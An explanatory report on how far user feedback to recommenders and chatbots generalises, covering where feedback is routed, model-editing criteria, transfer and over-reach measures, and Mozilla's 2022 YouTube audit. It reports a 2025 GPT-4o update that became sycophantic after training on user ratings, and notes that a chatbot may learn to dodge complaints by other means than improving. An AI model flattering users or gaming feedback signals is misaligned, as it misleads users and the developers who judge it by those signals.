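# Whether user feedback on deployed AI systems generalises beyond the context where it was given

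## What happens to a user's feedback

Most public AI products let people object to the output, whether with a "dislike" button under a video, a thumbs-down beside a chatbot's answer, or a reply that complains. Someone who objects usually wants more than the removal of a single bad item. TikTok's *Limiting unwanted content* (2019), a guide for users of the short-video app, contains a typical case. A user comes across a video of someone doing push-ups to heavy metal, doesn't like it, holds a finger on the screen and taps "Not Interested". TikTok promised that the user would then see "less of that sort of video". But the tap is the same whether the user is tired of push-ups, is tired of exercise videos generally, dislikes heavy metal, or dislikes that creator.

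Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, use the example of a user who wants no emojis in emails to the boss. Suppose a chatbot writes this user such an email, full of emojis, and the user marks the answer as bad. The user presumably wants no emojis in the next email to the boss, and perhaps none in other work emails, but may still want them in birthday messages to friends. How far the correction reaches depends first on where the company's software sends the feedback. It can end up in a log that nobody acts on, in a profile of that one user, in a memory or instruction that the chatbot reads later, or in the model that serves everyone.

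### The systems and the signals

TikTok's feed comes from a recommender system, software that picks a few items for each person from a large stock of videos, posts or products. It uses the person's past behaviour to predict how they will react to each item. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes the design at the social network X, where a model scores posts using the user's past interactions to get more likes and fewer blocks.

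A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends partly on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and are the same for every user. It also depends on the text the model is given, which includes the conversation so far and any instructions or notes the product adds.

A feedback signal is anything a user does that a deployed AI system records as approval or disapproval of its output. Microsoft's advice to designers defines explicit feedback as information that a user gives intentionally to improve the system, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what the system gathers from ordinary behaviour, such as skipping a video or rephrasing a request that a chatbot got wrong. TikTok relies heavily on implicit feedback. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*,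 Kaplan, Patel and colleagues report that its feed begins with inferences from behaviour such as how long a new user watches particular videos.

Implicit signals are far more plentiful than ratings, but harder to interpret. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of design advice, points out that a person may interact with an item in order to dismiss it, or out of passing curiosity. Reactions in conversation are no easier to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from users' reactions, lists reactions that should not count as a clear verdict, including thanks for the effort rather than the result, sarcasm, hedging, silence, and moving on without comment. Such reactions are probably a good share of what people do when a chatbot disappoints them.

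A deliberate rating shows more clearly whether a user liked something, but it may not show what they liked or disliked about it. Google PAIR imagines a user of a video site who wants more videos about parenthood, while the model treats the feedback as a request for more videos from the same creator.

### A log that nobody acts on

All feedback is first recorded, and some of it is never used. Google PAIR compares messages that a running app might show after a user gives feedback. "Thanks for your feedback" doesn't commit the company to any change, while "Your next run recommendation won't include hills" commits it to one the user can check.

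Staff may still count logged complaints or read them for common themes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company, which makes ChatGPT, tries out a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a system. A thumbs-down in the test counts against a whole version of the model but doesn't specifically address the answer that prompted it.

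Users can rarely tell whether their rating is used beyond the conversation they rated. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the entire conversation around a rating "may be used" for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets similar terms for the chatbot Claude. Anthropic stores the rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the rating, and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. Claude therefore cannot learn anything about a particular user from their thumbs-down, which can only help change the product for everyone, if it changes anything.

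### A profile of one user

A recommender keeps a profile of what each user has watched, liked, skipped and rejected. On YouTube, a user can reject a video with "Not interested" or its source with "Don't recommend channel". YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* says that this feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations" and that users can delete it later. Any effect is limited to that user's recommendations. Even if a million people reject the same video, a newcomer may still find it at the top of the feed.

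The software may use feedback just to filter out some content, without changing the model's later recommendations. Google PAIR warns that users who expect their feedback to tune the model may end up confused and frustrated when it acts as a filter instead. A dislike can affect recommendations of similar videos only if the recommender uses it in its predictions and has learned what a dislike implies.

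Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, measured how much a dislike changes what a system recommends next. They worked at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users, and studied the model that selects hundreds of candidates from the full stock before another model ranks them. In 2,000 simulations, a simulated user consumed a series of recommended items. At the fiftieth, the user watched for a long time and either pressed dislike or didn't, and the researchers compared the recommendations that followed.

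A simulated user disliked items in the same way with three versions of a recommendation model. The dislikes changed nothing in the first version, which made no use of them. When the engineers added dislikes to the viewing history that the model takes as input, recommendations similar to the rejected item fell by about 23%. When they also trained the model on dislikes as examples of what not to recommend, recommendations fell by 61% for items with similar content and 64% for items by the same creator.

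Those figures describe one component in isolation. The effects were much smaller in the live product, where other components also respond to dislikes. Including dislikes in both the history and the training cut the rate of dislikes on the homepage by 2.44%. The 0.34% drop from adding them to the history alone was not statistically significant.

### A memory that the chatbot reads later

Chatbots can keep notes on a user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which the user writes as standing guidance, from memory, which develops across conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a system, described in its *Dreaming*, in which a background process composes a memory from many past chats. The user can review a summary and correct it. OpenAI lists instructions like "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that such a memory can hold.

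A note saved in a chatbot's memory for one user doesn't change the language model itself, so it has no effect on anybody else's chatbot. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use feedback in words, likewise distinguishes methods that leave the model unchanged from methods that change it through training.

Even for that person, a correction carries over to later chats only if three steps succeed. The software must save the correction, and ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every conversation. In a later chat, the software must retrieve the saved note, and ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response. The model must then follow the note. The user can't tell which step failed, because in each case Stan comes up again. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own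 figures for how well ChatGPT followed remembered preferences. The score rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, so users still have to repeat many reminders.

A memory can keep the user's words, which gives it an advantage over a thumbs-down, which records only disapproval. For example, a note that reads "no emojis in emails to my boss" includes the limits of the request.

### The shared weights

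Changing a model's weights means training it again. Fine-tuning is further training, often on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Once the developer releases the fine-tuned model, it answers all the model's users.

A thumbs-down is hard to fine-tune on because it marks an answer as poor without supplying a better one. Developers often get around this by training a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives cost as the reason for using a reward model, which stands in for human judges so that people need to rate only a limited number of answers.

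In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fine-tunes a language model on instructions and then trains a reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

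In April 2025, OpenAI used ChatGPT's thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to its model GPT-4o. The updated model, fully released on 25 April, was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI thinks the ratings, together with other changes in the update, probably amplified the problem, and it began to withdraw the model three days later. People who had never rated an answer also got the flattery. A user could not undo the training by deleting a rating, in the way that YouTube's users can delete a rejection, and OpenAI had to restore the whole previous model.

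Some developers let ratings influence the model's weights less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, describes models that predict users' thumbs ratings as unsuitable for direct training, partly because people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Training on the predictions would therefore reward pleasantries. The developers instead used the predictions as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

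Recommenders also have shared weights, and their developers may train them directly on live users' signals instead of using a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in an A/B test of a video recommender. Watch time rose by 0.61% with direct training and by 0.54% with a reward model, so the choice made little difference to that measure.

A single piece of feedback can take more than one of these routes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a dislike was recorded in one user's history and also used to train the model that all users shared. A complaint to a chatbot may enter the chatbot's memory of that user within days and a training set months later. Finding out why a correction failed or spread therefore requires knowing which routes it took.

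### How a later context can differ

The context is the set of circumstances in which a system acts, and the original context is the one in which the user gave the feedback. A later context can differ from it in at least seven ways, often in several at once:

- The item is new: another clip of push-ups to heavy metal, or another email to the boss.
- The source is different, as when a second creator posts the same kind of video.
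- The page is different. Someone who rejects a video on YouTube's Home page may meet a similar one in the list beside whatever they watch next.
- Time has passed. A correction may fade within the hour, or it may outlive its purpose: OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that still suggests takeaways in Singapore after the user has flown home.
- The user is someone else, who never gave the feedback and may not share the taste behind it.
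- The language is different, for instance when a person complains in English and later writes in Spanish.
- The kind of task is different. A model that people corrected as a conversation partner may now be writing software or shopping on somebody's behalf.

Where feedback goes limits how far it can generalise. A rejection recorded in a user's profile on a video site can apply to new items, sources and pages, but not to other users. A change in the model's weights can in principle affect any of the seven contexts. Researchers have to test how much of that range a correction actually covers.

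### Too little carry-over and too much

To test whether feedback generalises, researchers look at a held-out context, one where users gave no feedback. A change there counts as transfer if the feedback caused it and people wanted it there. Over-reach is a change that the feedback caused in behaviour or contexts nobody meant it to affect.

Most users would recognise the problem of feedback carrying over too little. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports an experiment with automated TikTok accounts, in which rejected topics could return within minutes once an account stopped pressing “Not Interested”. Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* likewise says YouTube users might see the same recommendations again after a while.

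Stephan and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which a model applies feedback too broadly. When they added a one-sentence correction, like the one about emojis, to a language model's prompt, the model also applied it where it was irrelevant. Another of their corrections asks for only code in reply to specific Python questions. A model that overgeneralises it might reply with bare code when asked whether Python is more popular than another language. Among the existing methods they tested, those that followed a correction more closely where it applied also tended to change the model's other answers more. Their own method trains on examples of where the correction applies and where it doesn't. It reduced overgeneralisation by 30% and followed the corrections about as well as prompting did.

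So a developer who keeps strengthening a correction until the complaints stop risks causing damage. The person who complained may not notice it, because it can appear in kinds of requests they never make or in other people's conversations. Judging whether a correction is excessive also requires some view of what the user meant. If TikTok dropped all heavy metal from a feed after the push-up video, that would be excessive for a user who was tired of push-ups but right for one who can't stand the music.

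## Deciding how far a correction should reach, and measuring whether it did

### What one rejection leaves open

In June 2026, YouTube announced that it was removing the dislike button from Shorts, its feed of short videos, but keeping it on longer videos. The company explained that a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". A viewer who only minded the sound might still want more videos on the same topic. PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts removes dislike button adds heart icon and 2x speed* reports that the "Not Interested" option will now prompt viewers for specific reasons.

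Someone who rejects the push-up video may object to its tone rather than its topic or creator, or may not want it at that moment. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people who use platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many skipped or clicked on purpose to steer their feed, sometimes only to make it more varied. Li and colleagues describe a student who skips videos she typically enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. If the software treats each skip as dislike of the topic, it will misjudge her taste.

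One rejection is also weak evidence of what somebody dislikes in general. *CoNRec* (2026), which presents a system for predicting users' dislikes, found that the next item a user rejected matched their strongest dislike only 7% of the time and one of their four strongest 17% of the time. The 17% rose to 48% when the researchers looked at the next seven days instead of the next rejection.

Chatbot users can explain what they mean, but often don't. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) gave instructions like "Improve the flow", which could apply to one paragraph or to everything the chatbot writes. It may also be unclear which answer a complaint is about. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats all feedback as a reaction to the latest answer, but acknowledges that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one.

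Asking for more detailed ratings doesn't always help. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, studied ratings of AI-generated images, where the right standard depends on the use. For example, someone may want photorealistic owls for a presentation but less realistic ones for a T-shirt. The researchers trained some reward models on a single overall score, and others on up to twelve separate qualities, such as brightness, distortion and whether the picture showed the requested objects. The models trained on the single score predicted people's preferences better, perhaps partly because an AI model had supplied the detailed scores. Detailed ratings did help in an artificial test where the researchers knew which qualities mattered. Giving people a list of reasons to choose from is probably useful only to the extent that the list matches the reasons they actually have.

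### Writing down the intended scope

Suppose users complain about long answers in coding chats, and the chatbot's travel answers then get shorter too. Whether this counts as transfer or over-reach depends on the correction's intended scope, meaning the contexts in which it should have changed the behaviour. People who disagree about that scope can agree on what happened, so more data won't settle their argument.

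The intended scope of a correction has to be written down before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a company can claim it meant to change whatever changed, and an outside auditor can fail a product for not doing something it was never meant to do. YouTube, for example, has argued that its controls are not supposed to block whole topics.

Researchers have dealt with this problem most carefully in model editing, a field that tries to change particular outputs of a language model without retraining it from scratch. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) note that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they specify it with examples. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" should also change. They call this question a hard in-scope example because the model has to work out a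 consequence of the edit. A hard out-of-scope example is a question that looks related to the edit but whose answer shouldn't change, such as a question about the type of one warship after an edit about another.

The same can be done for behaviour. Stephan and colleagues, whose corrections included the one about emojis, tested each correction on in-scope prompts, on unrelated prompts, and on "near-scope" prompts that resembled the in-scope ones but fell outside the scope. If a user complains about long coding answers, the written scope for shorter answers might include debugging requests and exclude medical questions.

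Some cases will be hard to sort. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The new fact doesn't determine whether both are now American, Canadian or something else, so nobody can mark the model's answer. Feedback on behaviour can be similarly unclear. Someone who dislikes long coding answers may or may not also want a shorter explanation of a spreadsheet formula. A tester can ask the users, or leave such cases out of the score and report their results separately.

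If a developer leaves the reach of a correction to the training process, the result depends on the starting model and on quirks of the training method. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that many different models can fit the same edit perfectly yet behave differently on every other question. They tested MEMIT, an established editing method, on facts that link a subject to an answer through one relation, such as a person's place of work. The edited models often acted as if the rule were "whenever this subject appears, give the new answer". When asked about a different fact concerning the same subject, they preferred the new answer to the correct one in 70–75% of cases, depending on the model.

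### Three criteria from model editing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out three tests for an edit. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model now answers as intended. Generalisation is the share of equivalent questions, usually rephrasings, that get the new answer. Locality is the share of unrelated questions that get the same answer as before. In symbols, if *f* is the original model and *f′* the edited one, the ideal edit satisfies:

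- *f′(x)* = the new answer, for every question *x* in scope
- *f′(x)* = *f(x)*, for every question *x* out of scope

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes these as the field's traditional tests, but later work has shown that easy versions of all three overstate how well the editing methods work.

Rephrased questions proved too easy a test of generalisation. Yao and colleagues edited the language model GPT-J with ROME, a method that rewrites a small part of a model's weights, and the edited model gave the new answer on 87% to 95% of rephrased questions. Its accuracy was 51% on questions that needed one further step of reasoning from the new fact, and 37% when they replaced the subject's name with an alias or synonym. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) also found that prominent methods often failed to update related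 facts, and that putting the new fact into the model's prompt worked best.

Locality scores depend on which unrelated questions the tester picks. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested Mitchell and colleagues' system, which stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a new question falls in scope. The system preserved the original behaviour on 89% of questions about similar subjects, but on only 33% of unrelated questions about the same subject. The classifier probably relied too much on the subject's name.

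Laboratory tests can overstate even reliability. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticises a common procedure that checks whether the model predicts each word of the correct answer when given the correct words before it, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. Every method did worse when the model had to write the answer by itself.

An editing method can score well on one criterion and poorly on another. After 3,000 successive edits to a Llama model, the method in *KLOD* (2026) had 99.7% reliability but only 44.75% locality on a standard set of facts, and that was the highest locality of any editing method compared. A developer who checked only the edited questions would have missed the low locality.

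User feedback mostly concerns behaviour rather than facts, but researchers have tried editing some model behaviours too. Mitchell and colleagues changed a small chatbot's attitude to bananas from positive to negative, and used questions about other topics to check that its other opinions had not changed. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports less success in editing a model to evaluate work as a particular expert would. The edits made small useful shifts, but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own. The criteria used to judge model edits are therefore easier to apply to user feedback than the editing methods themselves.

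The criteria for model editing need some adapting. An edited fact is either right or wrong, but a chatbot gives long answers in some proportion of coding chats, and feedback may reduce that proportion without bringing it to zero. A chatbot also words its answers differently each time, so a tester can't establish locality by checking that the output is identical. The tester should instead compare how often the unwanted behaviour occurs before and after the feedback. It should become rarer where users complained about it and elsewhere within the intended scope, and stay equally common outside that scope.

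### Effect, transfer ratio and over-reach

The basic measure is the effect of the feedback in one context. To calculate it, a tester records how often the unwanted behaviour occurs before and after the feedback, both in a group that gives feedback and in a control group that gives none:

**effect = change in the feedback group − change in the control group**

A negative effect means that feedback made the behaviour rarer. Comparing against the control group removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a software update in the middle of the test, but only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the feedback. The best way to ensure that is to assign people or test accounts to the groups at random.

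When a developer uses feedback to retrain a model that everybody uses, people who gave no feedback can't serve as the control group, because they get the new model too. The developer has to keep a random group of users on the old model.

Transfer can then be expressed as a fraction of the original improvement:

**transfer ratio = effect in the held-out context ÷ effect in the original context**

A ratio of 1 means the correction worked as well in the held-out context as where users gave it. A ratio of 0 means it didn't carry over, and a negative ratio means the behaviour moved in the opposite direction. A high ratio counts as a success only in contexts within the written scope.

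Over-reach is the same effect calculated for behaviour that should not have changed. It should be reported separately, because an overall score can hide it. Stephan and colleagues averaged how well a model followed the correction where it applied with how little the model changed elsewhere. On this overall score, putting the correction in the prompt (0.59) and asking the model to reason first about whether the correction applied (0.58) were nearly equal. But the first method scored 0.68 for following the correction and 0.50 for unwanted change, while the second scored 0.40 and 0.25. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about compliance or about avoiding side effects.

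The total number of correct answers can hide the same trade-off. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), a model revised its answers to 200 problems after two kinds of automatic feedback. With the first kind, it corrected five wrong answers but made three right ones wrong, ending with 126 correct. With the second, it corrected one wrong answer and made no right ones wrong, ending with 125.

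When a tester averages changes across many protected behaviours, increases and decreases can cancel out. Stephan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring the sign of each change. But then random variation doesn't cancel out either, so the average is above zero even if the model hasn't changed. The tester needs to know how large that average would be for two samples from the same unchanged model.

It is hard to guess in advance which behaviours need protecting. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three language models towards one of 24 tendencies at a time, such as cooperation or sycophancy, and measured what happened to the others. An untargeted tendency typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one (median 0.27). Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation, for instance, made all three models comply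 more with harmful requests, a side effect that would be easy to miss. These were deliberate training experiments, not user feedback, so the one-quarter figure is only a rough guide to how much over-reach to expect.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a chatbot keeps a separate memory for each user, and people have criticised its long answers in coding chats. Before measuring how these complaints affect answers on other topics, researchers decide that travel answers should get shorter too, while medical answers should stay the same length, because people asking about symptoms or medicines need the detail.

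The researchers set up 2,000 test accounts and randomly choose 1,000 to complain once, in a coding chat, that the answer was too long. The other 1,000 have the same chat without complaining. Each account asks one coding, one travel and one medical question before the chat, and a new question of each kind a week after it. They count an answer as long if it exceeds 300 words.

| Context | Long answers, feedback group | Long answers, control group | Effect |
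|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (original context) | 60% → 30% | 60% → 55% | −25 points |
| Travel (held-out, should change) | 50% → 35% | 50% → 45% | −10 points |
| Medical (should stay the same) | 80% → 70% | 80% → 78% | −8 points |

For coding answers, the rate fell by 30 percentage points in the feedback group and by 5 in the control group, so the effect of the complaint is −25 points. The effect for travel answers is −10 points, which is 0.4 times the coding effect (10 ÷ 25). This is the transfer ratio.

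It also reduced the share of long medical answers by 8 percentage points, almost as much as in travel. The chatbot seems to have learned something closer to "be brief" than to the intended rule. A shorter medical answer may still contain everything important, so the drop doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. To check for harm, the researchers would have to read the answers and, for example, count missing warnings.

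Some evidence suggests that brevity spreads like this. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models by adding a learned direction to their internal activity, and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. About 64% of the variation in those effects followed a single pattern, largely a trade-off between elaboration and terseness, in which initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help rose or fell together. Steering works differently from a complaint, but a test of shorter answers should probably also check that explanations keep their depth.

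The size of the groups depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they compare only the final rates in the two groups, *p₁* and *p₂*. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. Each group then needs about

***n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²**

accounts, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the standard statistical values for those two choices. For travel, the rates are 45% and 35%:

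*n* = 7.84 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 373

The same formula gives 58 accounts per group for coding and 468 for medical questions. A test large enough to show that the correction worked can therefore be far too small to show whether it spread. Detecting a 5-point difference in travel answers, between 45% and 40%, would require about 1,530 accounts per group.

Calculating the full effect also requires subtracting the rates from before the feedback, which have their own sampling errors. If an account's earlier and later answers are unrelated, this roughly doubles the number of accounts needed, so the example uses 1,000 per group. Asking ten questions from each account is less informative than using ten times as many accounts, because answers to the same account tend to be similar.

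Ratios are even less certain. With 1,000 accounts per group, the 95% interval for the travel effect runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the errors in the two contexts are independent, the interval for the transfer ratio is roughly 0.14 to 0.66. The researchers could say with some confidence that the correction partly carried over, but not whether a fifth or three-fifths of the effect did.

### How the measurement can mislead

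Without the control group, the example would have overstated the transfer ratio as 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 and the over-reach as 10 points instead of 8. The error can be much larger in studies of real users, because people who press dislike differ from people who don't. Wang and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the influence of a dislike from everything else the user was doing when working from a platform's logs, so they compared simulated users with identical histories. With real users, researchers can randomise the signal, as the Mozilla Foundation did with a browser button that sent YouTube different kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the user's group.

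When feedback changes a model's weights, comparing the new model with the old one may not be enough to isolate the effect of the feedback. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on neutral data, designed to encourage no particular tendency. In the model they examined most closely, this still shifted the tendencies by about half as much as a typical side effect of targeted training. A developer therefore needs a second control, a model given the same amount of training on neutral examples, to measure what the users' ratings contributed.

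A transfer ratio means little if the correction hardly worked where it was given. If the coding effect had been −1 point and the travel effect −3, the ratio would be 3, as if the correction had worked three times better in travel chats, though both figures could easily be noise. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of their 240 runs from the analysis of side effects because the targeted tendency had barely moved. This is sensible for a ratio, but the report should still include the failures, because readers need to know how often corrections do nothing where users gave them, as well as how well the rest carried over.

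A behaviour that is already rare can't fall much. If only 4% of travel answers had been long to begin with, eliminating them would have been an effect of 4 points, and the ratio could not have exceeded 0.16. Someone might conclude that the feedback hardly carried over when it had worked perfectly. Over-reach can also go unnoticed if the test prompts give the affected behaviour no chance to occur. Simple factual questions, for example, wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had become curt with upset customers. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, including coding problems, emotional outbursts and borderline-harmful requests.

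Percentage changes and changes in percentage points can also lead to different conclusions. A fall from 60% to 30% and a fall from 4% to 2% both halve the rate, but the first spares users fifteen times as many unwanted answers. In the invented example, long answers to coding questions were 45% less common in the feedback group than in the control group, and long answers to travel questions were 22% less common. The ratio of those percentages would be 0.49 instead of 0.40. The 61% reduction that Wang and colleagues measured after a dislike was also a relative change, so it doesn't show how many similar videos were left. Hunter and colleagues used log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a behaviour divided by the chance of its absence, which magnify differences near 0% and 100%. There are good reasons to use each measure, but the tester should choose one before seeing the results, and publish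 the raw rates.

Held-out test prompts are often similar to the training prompts. Stephan and colleagues had GPT-4 generate prompts in a set of categories for each correction, then used 80% of each category for training and validation and the rest for testing, so the test prompts were new but came from the same categories. Success on such a test is good evidence that a correction holds for new requests of a similar kind, but weaker evidence about requests that nobody thought to generate. A more demanding test can change the conclusion. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that training on signals from user feedback improved a model's results on one common benchmark but not on a harder one. In the invented example, a second set of coding questions would show little about transfer, and travel questions written by real customers would show more than ones the developer wrote using the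 same method.

Scoring success with the same rating the system was trained to improve can also mislead a developer. If a company trains its chatbot to receive fewer "too long" complaints and then counts those complaints, the number may fall because the answers improved, because the chatbot learned another way to avoid complaints, or because annoyed users left. Wang and colleagues guarded against this in their live test by also measuring dismissals, a signal they had not trained on. The number of users who dismissed items fell by 2.05%, while viewers fell by only 0.14%, so the drop in dismissals wasn't just the result of people leaving.

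For language models, the rater is often another AI model. In one of Hunter and colleagues' methods, the same judge model provided the reward during training and then scored the result. They had a second model re-score 1,200 answers from across the study, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but both judges used the same scoring instructions, so any mistake in those instructions would have affected both. People who never saw the instructions would be a more independent check, but Hunter and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks.

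## Auditing YouTube's controls across videos, channels and pages

Much of the public evidence on how widely a rejection affects YouTube's recommendations comes from two experiments from 2022. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of Firefox, gave volunteers an extra button and recorded what YouTube recommended to them afterwards. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran scripted accounts that filled their feeds with one topic and then tried to remove it. Both experiments found that rejections affect the homepage more than the list beside a playing video. But "Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's experiment and the most effective in Michigan's. YouTube has changed its controls since then, so these results describe the site only as it was in 2022.

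### One button with five hidden settings

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) draws on 22,722 volunteers who installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos and recommendations. The button looked the same to everyone, but the extension randomly assigned each user to a group that determined what the button did. In four groups, pressing it sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the user's watch history, and in the fifth it sent nothing.

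Mozilla compares the fifth group to patients who receive a placebo. People in this group had also pressed a button to reject a video, which made them a fair comparison for people whose button worked.

Most volunteers never used the button, but Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of them rejected at least one video between December 2021 and June 2022. They made 30,314 rejections, about five each. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and had enough information to analyse about 163 million pairs.

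The researchers then had to decide which pairs of videos were similar. Mozilla points out that two videos about different games may look alike to someone who doesn't play, but not to a fan. The researchers wrote a policy covering several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject or the same political opinion, and 24 graduate students at the University of Exeter used it to label 44,434 pairs. The students didn't know why a volunteer had rejected a video, so if someone objected only to the presenter, a later video on the same subject could count as a failure even though the volunteer would have welcomed it.

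Mozilla trained a model on these labels to judge the remaining pairs from the videos' titles, channels, descriptions and transcripts. Mozilla reports that the model was about 93% accurate, which was good enough to estimate how common similar recommendations were overall, but not to detect small differences between the groups. The comparisons between buttons therefore use only the pairs the students labelled.

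### What a rejection changed

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that in the group whose button did nothing, about 2.3% of later recommendations resembled the rejected video. Without YouTube's controls, a person would therefore have seen about 23 similar videos in 1,000 recommendations after rejecting one.

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. If the 43% applied to all recommendations, the 23 would fall to about 13, but this is a rough calculation because Mozilla had chosen most of the pairs the students labelled so as to include many likely matches. The students judged 22% of their pairs to be bad recommendations, about ten times the rate among recommendations in general.

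The "Don't recommend channel" button is the easiest to judge because its intended effect is clear from its name. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". Because Mozilla rounded both figures, the reduction could be from 57% to 89%. The researchers also found the remaining 0.1% when they looked only at the first week.

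The same button also reduced similar videos from other channels, and did so more effectively than the other three controls. Someone who rejected one political commentator's channel, for example, might also see fewer videos like his from a news network. Mozilla suggests two explanations. YouTube may treat the signal as disapproval of more than the channel. Or, because the user now sees less of the channel, they may click on fewer videos of that kind, and YouTube may gradually lower its estimate of their interest. In the second case, the wider effect would come from the user's changed behaviour and might disappear if they found similar videos elsewhere and kept watching.

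All the controls worked slightly better on the homepage than in the sidebar, the list of suggestions beside a playing video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube can base the sidebar on the video being watched, and so may give less weight to past feedback there.

Mozilla also compared recommendations made within a week of the rejection, within four weeks, and later. Similar recommendations became rarer over time, but the effect of the feedback didn't change significantly. The overall decline was probably due to changes in what was popular, or to YouTube giving less weight to old interests.

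Volunteers, however, had the impression that their corrections wore off. One removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history, and over the next three months YouTube recommended dozens of videos in the same format and the rejected video itself. "Eventually it always comes back," another volunteer said. Mozilla's figures suggest that most corrections of this kind were weak from the start and didn't fade over time.

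### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the purpose of the buttons. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told reporters that YouTube's "controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers (Deccan Herald). YouTube's help page at the time described only ways "to influence" recommendations, as quoted in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* (Lodewick, 2022).

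This is a reasonable objection to part of Mozilla's method. Mozilla counted every similar video after a rejection as a bad recommendation, though it acknowledged that one rejection need not suppress a whole topic. But a control could prevent far more than 11% of similar videos without coming close to filtering out a viewpoint. Users also could not have known from the words "Not interested" that the effect would be so small.

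YouTube's other claim is easier to test. According to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022), Hernandez said that viewers could "block a video or channel from being recommended to them in the future". If the block always worked, Mozilla would have found no recommendations from blocked channels, but it found about one in 1,000.

There are at least two innocent explanations for why channels came back. A volunteer may have found one of the channel's videos through search and watched it, giving YouTube a reason to recommend the channel again, though Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case. Some of the channels may also never have been blocked. Mozilla notes that its extension sent a "Dislike" whenever it couldn't send the intended signal, and YouTube offered "Don't recommend channel" in the menu of a recommendation but not in the video player, where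 Mozilla's button also appeared.

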